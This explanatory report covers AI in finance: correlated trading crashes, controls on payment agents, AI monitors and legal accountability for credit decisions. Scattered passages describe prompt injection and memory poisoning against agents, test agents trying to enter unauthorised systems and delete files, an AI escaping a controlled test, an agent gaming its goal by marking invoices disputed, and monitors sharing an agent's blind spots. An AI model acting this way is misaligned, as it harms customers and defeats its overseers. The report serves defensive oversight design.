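Turning off an algorithm may be sensible for one firm but harmful if many do it together. Markets depend on firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. Suppose ten of these firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares, and all have set their algorithms to stop if the price falls 2%. A sale that pushes the price down 2% removes all ten buyers, and the next seller may have to accept a far lower price. If the firms had chosen different limits, some would still be buying.

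During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, many automated trading systems paused when prices fell sharply, according to the official investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator. Firms then had to decide whether it was safe to continue, and some withdrew from the market. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those moments earlier. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

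Firms could react more alike if they train similar AI models on similar data. The Financial Stability Board notes that large asset managers and firms that trade by computer were early adopters of machine learning. Even if each firm has a working kill switch, none can see how many others are about to use theirs.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could either calm markets or make crises worse, depending on the size of the shock and the goals that firms give their systems. After a small shock, an AI system may profit by buying assets that have become cheap, which supports prices, but after a large one its best option may be to sell before everyone else does. If many systems sell at once, a crisis that once took days or weeks could develop in minutes or hours.

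Central bankers might then have too little time to meet and agree on a response. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore suggest emergency lending that starts automatically under rules set in advance. They also want authorities to have their own AI systems, which could communicate with those of private firms and test how the firms' systems would react in a crisis.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress. It responded mainly by planning to monitor firms' use of AI more closely. The European Central Bank, in a 2024 article on AI and financial stability, argued that the danger depends on how widely firms adopt the technology and how few suppliers they rely on.

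Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is mostly theoretical. It probably applies to trading sooner than to the rest of finance, because a bank that needs a committee's approval to cut off a borrower can't do so in minutes. Automatic central bank lending could also encourage firms to take more risk, since they would know exactly when to expect a rescue. A central bank can avoid promising a rescue by deciding each case itself, but it has to be able to decide before the market collapses.

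## What changes when the algorithm can act as well as recommend?

An AI agent can move money or change a customer's records before anyone sees its work, so a person who checks only the result may be too late. Banks therefore have to decide in advance what an agent may do alone, and make their other systems enforce those limits. The Financial Stability Board strengthened its guidance on this in October 2026. Financial firms already use agents, but in their comments on the guidance they described their controls in far more detail than their results.

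### From one answer to many actions

A credit-scoring model produces a number that has no effect on the borrower until a person or another system uses it. An agent starts from a goal, such as paying a supplier, and chooses the steps itself. It can search a database, read an email, run other software or pass part of the job to another agent. What it finds at one step affects what it does next, so its developers can't list every possible sequence of steps beforehand.

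An agent that takes many steps also has more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Checking the last step may not reveal an earlier mistake, because a payment can look normal even if the agent took the account number from a forged invoice.

The risk depends more on what the bank lets the agent do than on the technology. Certavixx Technologies, in a comment on the Board's draft, gives the example of one model that drafts research summaries, recommends credit decisions to an underwriter and makes payments. The company argues that controls should depend on things like how much authority the bank has delegated and whether it can undo the action. A rule based on technology alone would lead the bank to supervise the summaries too closely or the payments too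 loosely.

### A payment agent, step by step

Suppose the bakery's bank offers business customers an agent that pays their suppliers. The owner has ordered an oven for the second shop and forwards the £8,000 invoice to the agent. The bank might divide the agent's possible actions like this.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice and match it to the bakery's order | Runs freely |
| Look up the supplier in the bakery's list of payees | Runs freely |
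| Draft a payment | Runs freely |
| Pay an established supplier up to £2,500 | Runs freely, up to £5,000 a day in total |
| Pay between £2,500 and £25,000 | One person must approve |
| Pay more than £25,000 | Two people must approve |
| Add a supplier or change a supplier's account number | One person must approve, after telephoning the supplier |
| Open another customer's records | Forbidden |
| Change its own limits or delete its logs | Forbidden |

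The agent reads the invoice, finds the order and drafts the payment. The bank can easily undo these steps, so nobody needs to watch them. The payment is above £2,500, so the agent must wait for a payments officer at the bank to approve it.

Suppose a fraudster emails the bakery, pretending to be the oven supplier and giving a new account number. Without the rule on account numbers, the agent could update the supplier's record and draft a payment to the fraudster. The officer would then see an £8,000 payment to a known supplier for a real order, and would probably approve it. A bank that requires approval only for payments would miss the dangerous step, which was the change to the record, because it moved no money.

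Attackers can also hide instructions to the agent in a document or web page, a technique called prompt injection. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* lists this among the risks that may appear only once an agent is running, along with false entries planted in the agent's memory. DIGIT reported that one large life insurer found in tests that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

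If the £2,500 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, a misleading document may lead the agent to break it. The payment system itself therefore has to reject any larger payment that lacks an approval. JPMorgan suggests this kind of check for riskier agents at the moment they act. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account that collected its unwanted trades, but it had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order.

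### Where to set the approval limit

The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests human approval, or dual authorisation, for agents' transactions above a value that each firm sets.

A bank can estimate it from the cost of a review. Let *V* be the size of a payment, *q* the chance that it is wrong and *u* the share of the money that the bank could not recover. A reviewer catches a share *d* of wrong payments, and each review costs *r*. The review prevents an expected loss of *quVd*, so it pays for itself when

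*V* > *r* / (*qud*)

In the following example, a review costs £4 and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong payments.

| Payment | Chance that it is wrong | Share lost if wrong | Review pays for itself above |
|---|---|---|---|
| To an established supplier | 0.2% | 100% | £2,500 |
| To a supplier whose account number changed this week | 2% | 100% | £250 |
| Between a customer's own accounts | 0.2% | 10% | £25,000 |

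A single limit of £2,500 would let through too many payments to recently changed accounts and waste the officer's time on transfers the bank can reverse. Whether an action needs approval should therefore depend on its type as well as the amount. The calculation leaves out the cost of delaying genuine payments, which would raise the limits, and the harm to a customer who can't pay her staff because her money has gone, which would lower them.

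A limit on each payment also gives little protection if the agent can make many payments. Twenty payments of £2,400 add up to £48,000, and none of them needs approval. The bakery's daily limit of £5,000 prevents this, but if the same fault affected 2,000 customers, the bank could still lose £10 million in a day. The bank also needs a limit across all customers, much as ESMA expects trading firms to limit the running total of an algorithm's small orders.

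The bank requires dual authorisation, or approval by two people, for payments above £25,000. If each officer misses 20% of wrong payments and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. But if the second officer approves whatever the first approved, the pair will still miss 20%. Both may also miss a wrong account number if they read only the agent's summary, which might describe the number as correct. They should see the invoice and the history of the supplier's record, and at least one of them should check the number independently.

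### Too many requests for approval

A lower limit can be less safe, because it sends more requests to the same people. Suppose that with a £2,500 limit, 50 wrong payments a year reach the officer and she catches 80% of them, or 40. The bank then lowers the limit to £500. Now 120 wrong payments reach her, but she has so many more requests to review that she examines most of them only briefly and catches 30% of the wrong ones, or 36. Only 15 of those 36 are payments over £2,500, whereas she previously caught 40 of that size.

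Evidence from other financial work suggests this danger is real. Citigroup's London trader dismissed a long list of warnings without reading all of it, and the Chinese lender's loan officers did worse during their busiest hours. Neither case involved an AI agent, but the problem could easily be worse with agents because they can produce requests much faster than a loan applicant or a trader.

A bank can reduce the number of approval requests by grouping related steps. The officer could approve a plan to pay for the oven, including the supplier, the account and the maximum price, and the agent would request approval again only if something changed. This saves time if the plan is specific, but an officer who approves a plan to "settle the bakery's outstanding invoices" has approved payments she hasn't seen.

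### Access, identity and records

The principle of least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The payment agent needs access to the bakery's orders and list of payees, but not to other customers' files. The Board's draft applies the principle to sub-agents too. Otherwise, an agent with narrow access could get around its limits by passing a task to one with wider access.

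The draft also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transactions the agents prepare. For other systems, it recommends permissions that change with the circumstances. For example, the bank could let the agent edit the oven supplier's record only for five minutes after the officer approves the change. This would limit what an attacker could do with the agent at other times.

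Each agent also needs its own identity. If the payment agent logs in as the officer, the bank's records will show that she changed the supplier's account number. JPMorgan notes that an agent may act for itself, represent a particular person or have special rights within a system, and that the arrangement affects who must authorise it. When agents use other agents, one approval may pass through several of them before money moves, so JPMorgan wants records that show who gave the original permission and how it changed along the way.

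Under the draft, the bank would also log the important intermediate steps, including the data and tools the agent used, its reasoning at each decision and what it counted as success. Recording what the agent counted as success can reveal that it misunderstood its goal. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of overdue invoices might mark them all as disputed, which empties the list without paying anybody.

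Logs are less useful for explaining why an agent acted. The payment system's log is strong evidence of what the agent did, but the reasons an agent writes down may not be what determined its choice. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large capital markets firms, says it is unclear whether regulators will accept records of an agent's reasoning as an explanation.

Somebody must also be able to stop the agent, and the bank has to plan for half-finished tasks. If the payment system doesn't confirm the oven payment in time, an agent that tries again could pay the supplier twice. JPMorgan wants banks to assess whether an agent can avoid such repeated attempts, and whether it can pause or hand the task to a person when it can't finish safely.

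### What financial firms have put to work

Financial firms were already using agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work by June, according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). But several of the more detailed accounts describe tests or plans, which the table lists separately from agents already in use.

| Example | Stage | What people decide |
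|---|---|---|
| An agent that proposes fraud-detection rules at a large international bank | In use | Whether each rule takes effect |
| Agents at American and international banks, as their trade groups describe them | In use, at banks the groups don't name | Actions for which the bank's policy requires sign-off |
| A life insurer's agents | The account covers tests | The account covers how the agents failed |
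| JPMorgan's more advanced agents | The bank is building the controls | Irreversible or high-impact actions are where it considers human approval most important |

The fraud agent is the best-documented of these, but it can't put a rule into effect by itself. That makes it closer to a very capable recommender than to the payment agent in the example.

JPMorgan's statement describes "the control and governance framework we are building today" for more advanced agents in the future. The bank may well use simpler agents already, but the statement doesn't show that any of them moves customers' money without approval.

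Two trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers (2026), distinguish agents that carry out a narrow, fixed process from those with more freedom. They report that banks often supervise the narrow agents through ordinary testing and checks on results. For agents with more freedom, banks write policies that define where an agent may act alone, where a person must sign off and how someone can shut the agent down. Some banks also give agents their own identities and manage their access much as they would an employee's.

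This account comes from a lobbying letter and gives no figures for how many agents of each kind banks use, so it is better evidence of the rules banks have written than of how well those rules work. It is at least consistent with the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, in which broadly autonomous agents were rare.

### What changed between June and October

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its draft on 10 June 2026 and accepted comments until 22 July. More than 100 organisations and individuals responded, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). The final guidance followed on 15 October.

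Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) describes the main changes on agents.

| Subject | June draft | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must approve | At "appropriate checkpoints", for high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope | When the agent reaches a clear trigger that the firm has set according to risk |
| How closely people should watch | In a way that suits the risk, autonomy and importance of each use | More intensively in higher-risk uses |
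| How firms should regard agents | Adapt staff controls so as to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" |

The changes on approval mostly add clarity. The June draft already told firms to define which actions were forbidden and which needed a person's agreement, and it mentioned triggers for switching between forms of oversight. But a firm could claim to have an "appropriate checkpoint" while leaving the agent or its developers to judge when to use it. An auditor can test a clear trigger, such as any change to a supplier's account number.

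The removal of "synthetic employees" is a bigger change. The comparison had some merit, because a bank already knows how to give an employee a login, limited access, a manager and regular reviews, and an agent needs something similar. But a bank that treated an agent as a new member of staff might leave out limits that a person would never need. For example, an employee asked to clear the overdue invoices knows that she shouldn't mark them all as disputed, even if nobody has told her so. A warning that agents may interpret their goals "in unexpected ways" replaced the advice.

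JPMorgan and GFMA had objected to the term. They wanted firms to focus on whether they could trace and control what an agent did, even if the controls resembled those for staff. The advice disappeared, but banks can still use the underlying controls, including separate identities and limited access.

Reuters reports that the Board strengthened the text because of the comments, growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks agents pose. Regulators had also become more worried about AI systems getting around safeguards. In July, OpenAI's technology escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

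The guidance is voluntary, but Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says it is likely to influence supervisors. It could matter particularly in the United States, where federal banking regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers point out that the US guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use these systems.

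### What the industry objected to

Most of the industry's objections concerned how firms would have to apply the draft. In its *Response to Consultation*, the IIF, a global association of financial firms, called the draft's treatment of AI's benefits and risks fair and balanced.

GFMA's main concern was that supervisors might read the text as requiring a person to oversee every use of AI. For low-risk internal tools, it argued, automatic controls and alerts could work as well as manual review and be easier to sustain. It also wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works rather than by whether a review step exists. The draft suggested that a person should intervene when a language model starts producing offensive or illegal output. JPMorgan argued that in some cases automatic controls or a later review would be enough.

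These are reasonable arguments for a tool that summarises meetings. But GFMA thinks firms are best placed to develop their own ways of assessing which uses are low-risk. A firm that wants to spend less on reviewers would then have a reason to classify more of its agents as low-risk, and outsiders have no power under voluntary guidance to challenge that choice.

The industry also wanted more attention to agents that are already running. GFMA argued that approving an agent before launch isn't enough, because its abilities may change afterwards. An update to the underlying model or a new connection to another system could change them. The bakery's agent might pass every test in March, then gain access to a new database in May that lets it do something nobody tested.

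Banks often depend on suppliers for the tools to control what an agent does. According to GFMA, the large AI providers tend to offer their own safety controls and logging tools, which don't transfer easily from one provider to another. A bank that uses two providers may have to build its limits twice, and a gap in either set could let an agent do something the bank meant to block. This is another reason to put the most important limits in the bank's own payment system, where they apply whichever model the agent uses.

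The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers warned that strict rules for banks alone could push activity towards less regulated competitors. They also stressed the risk of adopting AI too slowly, especially in defending against fraud and cyberattacks.

Foveal Risk Advisory, by contrast, argued that the draft's practice on human oversight covers how an institution monitors its own agents but leaves out customers' payment rights when an agent acts. If the bakery's agent pays a fraudster, good logs will help the bank find out what went wrong, but they won't necessarily get the owner her money back.

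### Why banks want AI to monitor AI

If the payment agent handles 5,000 invoices a day in 20 steps each, it takes 100,000 steps a day. Checking each step for 30 seconds would take 833 hours, so the bank would need more than 100 full-time reviewers to watch one agent. If a second AI system checked every step and flagged 0.5% of them, people would have 500 to examine. At three minutes each, that would take 25 hours, or about three reviewers.

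The Board's draft accepts that monitoring may need to be continuous or done by AI, but keeps the firm and its staff accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that members of the international body for securities regulators are themselves experimenting with AI systems that assess other AI systems, which the body calls "AI as a judge".

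The two American bank groups go further, writing that firms have found AI oversight, combined with human monitoring at set stages, to be more accurate than human oversight in some contexts. Their letter includes no data to support this, but the claim is plausible for repetitive work. A monitoring system can compare every entry in a log with the agent's permissions, while a person is likely to lose concentration. The system can also detect warning signs the groups mention, such as an agent suddenly acting much faster or using far more computing power than usual.

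### When the monitor makes the same mistake

The main argument against relying on AI monitors is that a monitor may fail in the same cases as the agent, particularly if both use the same model or read the same misleading document. Testing the monitor alone may not reveal this.

Suppose fraudsters send the bank 10,000 forged invoices and the agent accepts 100 of them. In a separate test on all 10,000, the monitor misses 1,000, so it is 90% accurate. The number that get past both depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

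| | Unrelated mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries the agent accepts | 100 | 100 |
| Forgeries the monitor misses in its own test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Forgeries that get past both | 10 | 90 |

The monitor has the same score in both columns, but in the second it catches only 10 of the 100 forgeries that matter. The bank should therefore measure how often the monitor catches mistakes the agent has actually made. A second monitor built on the same model might not help much.

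A monitor from a different vendor may make different mistakes from the agent, though models trained on similar data can still share weaknesses. Giving the monitor different information probably helps more. If it reads the invoice, it could be misled by the same hidden instructions as the agent. Showing it only the proposed action and the supplier's payment history prevents this, and still lets it detect that the account number is new. But it then can't check whether the invoice matches the oven the bakery ordered.

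Simple rules are also useful here. The payment system's £2,500 limit doesn't depend on any text in the invoice, so a clever forgery can't change it. But the limit will let through a £900 payment to a fraudster, which a monitor that examines patterns across many customers might catch.

The monitor also needs to be able to pause the agent. If it only sends an alert and the officer takes half an hour to respond, an agent that processes 5,000 invoices a day around the clock will get through about 100 more. An automatic pause limits the damage, though it will delay some customers unnecessarily. The officer can then review what happened and decide whether to restart the agent, as staff at a trading firm do after an automatic halt.

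## Who answers for a decision that a person and an algorithm made together?

The lender usually answers to the customer for a refused loan, whether a person, a model or both made the decision. In the European Union, the company that supplied the credit score may have to answer too, and British regulators can penalise the senior manager in charge. The loan officer who reviewed the case rarely has to answer to the customer, but she can easily get the blame inside the bank.

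Suppose the bakery's bank refuses the £50,000 loan because the model gives a 14% chance of default. The owner trades in her own name, so data protection law in Europe protects her, though it would mostly not help a limited company. She wants to know why the bank refused her, whether anyone will look at her case again, and who pays if the refusal was wrong.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

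Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may make such a decision only if a contract with the applicant requires it, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result.

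Lenders could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an officer sign every refusal, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA gave her the score and explained roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the weight of each factor secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

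The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that argument. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency arrived at it.

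If the bakery's bank buys its scores from an agency and nearly always follows them, the owner can therefore demand an explanation from the agency. The agency also needs one of the three legal grounds for its own automated decision. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA such a ground.

The judgment doesn't specify how closely a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks did. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores probably meets that test, but one that reads their files and refuses 60% might not.

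The ruling's implications are also less clear for a bank that builds its own model. Züger and colleagues take the ruling to cover any process in which a person accepts a recommendation without further thought. That fits the purpose of the law, but the SCHUFA case involved a separate agency, and the CJEU was partly trying to close the gap between the agency and the bank. A bank with its own model has all the information it needs to explain a refusal, so the dispute would be about whether the officer's review was real.

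Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then produced a compromise draft that appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### What the explanation must contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She spent years trying to find out what had happened.

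The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her a copy of the algorithm isn't enough. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

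For the bakery, the bank might write that the fall in turnover over the past four months raised the estimated chance of default from 9% to 14%, and that it refuses loans when that chance is above 11.8%. The owner can answer this by pointing to the roadworks. She could do nothing if the bank told her only that her score was too low, and not much more if it sent her a page of equations.

The explanation also has to be true. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached its actual result if that differed from the one it gave the customer. A bank that uses a language model to write its refusal letters would therefore need to check that the reasons in them match what the scoring model did.

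A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because its method is a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### Who reviews the refusal, and who pays?

If the refusal was solely automated, the owner can normally ask the bank for a person to review it. If an officer genuinely considered the case the first time, Article 22 doesn't give her a second review. Oddly, an applicant whose refusal an officer rubber-stamped may therefore have stronger rights than one whose file an officer read carefully. A bank can avoid this by offering everyone an appeal.

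Under the GDPR, the owner can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation. If the bank and a credit agency are both responsible for the same harm, she can claim the full amount from either, and they can divide the cost between themselves. But she has to prove the harm, and even if the bank broke the law by failing to explain its decision, she may still have been too risky to get the loan.

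She probably won't get far by suing the model's supplier over a faulty product. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses such as a missed loan. A bank that bought a bad model can try to recover its own losses through its contract with the supplier. In its account of the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance, Skadden calls the bank's position an "accountability gap", because the bank stays legally accountable for a tool it didn't build.

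### What the AI Act adds from December 2027

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Lenders expected the resulting duties to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

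Many existing credit models will stay outside these duties for longer. The Act covers a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that launches a model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design won't have to comply, while a rival that launches one in January 2028 will. This gives banks a reason to keep old models, even though models can perform badly when conditions change, as the pandemic showed. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change.

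The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is generally both, while one that buys a model is usually only the deployer, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*.

Article 14 mainly covers how the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is running. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign this oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using the system, and stop using it if it has reason to think the system poses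 a serious risk.

These duties fall on the bank. If it assigns a loan officer to oversee the model but gives her no power to reject its recommendations, the bank, not the officer, has broken Article 26. However, the Act treats banks as meeting its monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in existing financial law, so supervisors might ask for little that is new.

Another provision, Article 86, lets an applicant ask the bank to explain the system's role in a decision that harmed her, even if a person made the final choice. That would help the bakery's owner where Article 22 doesn't. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect on lending before December 2027.

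### Britain's named managers

Britain inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British lender can now make fully automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, though tighter rules still apply if it relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, contest it, and get a person to intervene.

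The new law also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, a lender must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. An officer's signature alone is therefore not enough to count as meaningful involvement. But British lenders have less need to pretend that a person decided, because the law now allows solely automated decisions in most cases.

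The owner can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes with financial firms and can order the bank to pay. The bank's managers answer to regulators under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Britain introduced the regime for banks in 2016, after regulators had found it hard to hold any individual responsible for the financial crisis.

Under the regime, regulators must approve a bank's most senior managers, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The head of lending wouldn't be at fault merely because the model wrongly refused a bakery, but he might be if he had seen reports that the model was refusing sound businesses and had done nothing.

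A manager can't pass this responsibility to a supplier. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new IT system in 2018. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its outsourcing properly. The case didn't involve AI, but a bank that buys a credit model depends on its supplier in much the same way.

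The regime works best when one manager is clearly responsible for a problem. AI often falls under several managers' responsibilities, and most firms in the 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey named at least three accountable people or bodies. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee published a report on whether regulators were doing enough about AI in finance, and the regulators replied in April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules and doesn't plan to write new ones specifically for AI, but is preparing examples of good and poor practice.

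### American law requires reasons but not a review

An American bank would have to tell the owner its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, it must also give her the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell her she can ask for them. The bank can't just say she missed the required score, and the rule has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

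The official commentary on Regulation B deals directly with decisions that a person and a model share.

| How the bank refused the loan | What its reasons must cover |
|---|---|
| The score was too low, and the system refused | The facts the model scored |
| The score was high enough, but the officer refused | The facts the officer considered |
| The score fell in a middle band, and the officer then refused | Both |

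If the bank sends officers every applicant with a default risk between 8% and 16%, the bakery falls in that middle band. In the letter, the bank might cite the fall in turnover, which lowered the score, and the officer's doubts about the second shop's site. An officer who only clicked "agree" would have nothing to add, so the rule could reveal rubber-stamping, though it wasn't written for that purpose.

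Federal equal-credit law doesn't give the owner a right to have a person reconsider the decision. If the bank relied on a credit bureau's report about her, it must name the bureau, and she can dispute errors in the report. She can also sue the bank for breaking the equal-credit law. If she wins, the bank must pay for her actual losses and may have to pay up to $10,000 more in punitive damages.

Separate guidance covers responsibility for the model inside the bank. In April, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that the change withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

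The new guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means that experts examine a model critically and get it changed if necessary. They need enough knowledge to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to listen. A bank should also test models it buys, even if the supplier won't reveal the code.

The guidance is not compulsory. Regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative and agentic AI. Its aim is to protect the bank from losses, so a model that wrongly turns down bakeries counts as a problem mostly because the bank loses their business.

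### Singapore relies on supervisors

The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed in November 2025 are broader, covering all kinds of financial institutions and including generative AI and agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee the risks. Firms would keep a list of their AI systems and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. A model that refuses loans by itself would therefore need stricter controls than one an officer uses as a second opinion.

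Such guidelines aren't legally binding, but MAS can consider a firm's response to them when it assesses the firm's risk. Under its voluntary principles from 2018, firms are accountable for the models they buy as well as those they build, and should let customers appeal. The bakery's owner might get the same review in Singapore as in Germany, but she would depend on the bank's policy and pressure from its supervisor rather than on a right she could enforce herself.

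### Should a person check every output?

Most of these rules assume that a person who looks at a decision can improve it. But in May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board warned that reviewing individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they used AI.

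Firms had raised a similar problem with the Bank in February. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants saw traditional control methods coming under strain as generative systems and agents moved into core work.

An example from the Financial Stability Board's draft, which Skadden summarises, supports the officials. A midsize bank used generative AI to write the first draft of credit proposals, which cut the work from more than a day to 15 minutes. But the tool extracted financial figures correctly only about 80% of the time. If a proposal contains ten such figures and the errors are unrelated, about nine in ten proposals will have at least one wrong figure. A reviewer may correct them all, but she didn't choose the tool and probably can't replace it, so someone else has to answer for using it.

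The same example shows why a bank can't skip individual review. Until the tool improves, almost every proposal needs correcting before a credit committee sees it.

European officials put more weight on such checks. Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, said people should check the results when banks use AI to assess credit, and should do so at many points, not just at the end of a long chain of AI processes (Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*). Her colleague Alain Otaegui said banks could already fully automate identity checks, but should keep "some minimum level of human on the loop".

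The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The Bank of England and Financial Stability Board officials were discussing generative AI, whereas Merkeviciute's example was credit assessment, where each result can lead to someone being refused a loan. Checking at several points is also a way of overseeing the whole process.

The best argument for individual review is that even a good process makes mistakes that affect individual people. Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications a year and gets 98% of them right. That is a good record for the manager responsible for the process, but 200 applicants still got the wrong answer. The 9,800 correct decisions don't help a baker who was wrongly refused. She needs someone to hear about the roadworks and change the result.

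Her appeal can help the manager too. If ten shops on the same street appeal for the same reason, the bank learns that its model handles temporary closures wrongly. Neither the reviewer nor the manager can do the other's job, so if a bank makes only one of them responsible, no one will answer for some mistakes.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over what happened. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the firm behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

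Crootof lists taking the blame as one of the roles people can have, but objects that people in this role often get too little training or explanation of their job. Züger and colleagues conclude that nobody should have to accept liability for a result they have no means to influence.

Suppose an officer has four hours to review 90 refusals, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. She can review only 16 properly. If she signs all 90 and one refusal turns out to be wrong, the record will show her name beside it. Her manager may call it human error, but he set a workload that made her likely to miss most of the mistakes.

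The law gives the officer some protection, since the customer's claim is normally against the bank, but the bank can still discipline her. In Britain, regulators' conduct rules also apply to most bank staff personally and require them to work with due skill, care and diligence. A regulator would probably examine the manager's conduct closely before blaming an officer with 90 files, but she could lose her job long before a regulator got involved.

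A fair division of responsibility depends on what each party could have done differently.

| Who | What they control | What they need before they can fairly answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Whether to follow one recommendation | The full file, the model's reasons, time to read them and the power to approve the loan |
| Manager | Workload, targets and the rules for overrides | Reports on how reviews are going, and the budget to hire staff or slow the work down |
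| Lender | Whether to use the model, and where to set the cut-off | Evidence of how the model performs, and a contract that lets the bank test it and stop using it |
| Supplier | The model's design, data and updates | Knowledge of how the lender uses the scores |

A bank can give its officers the authority to override a model and still discourage them from using it. For example, it may require two extra signatures for an approval and none for a refusal, so an officer who is behind on her work will soon learn to refuse. She has even less reason to override the model if the bank counts every default on an overridden loan against her but never counts the good customers she turned away.

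Information matters just as much. If the supplier won't explain why the model gave the bakery a 14% chance of default, the officer can't judge whether that figure already accounts for the roadworks. The bank should then either get better information from the supplier or stop describing her signature as a check on the model.

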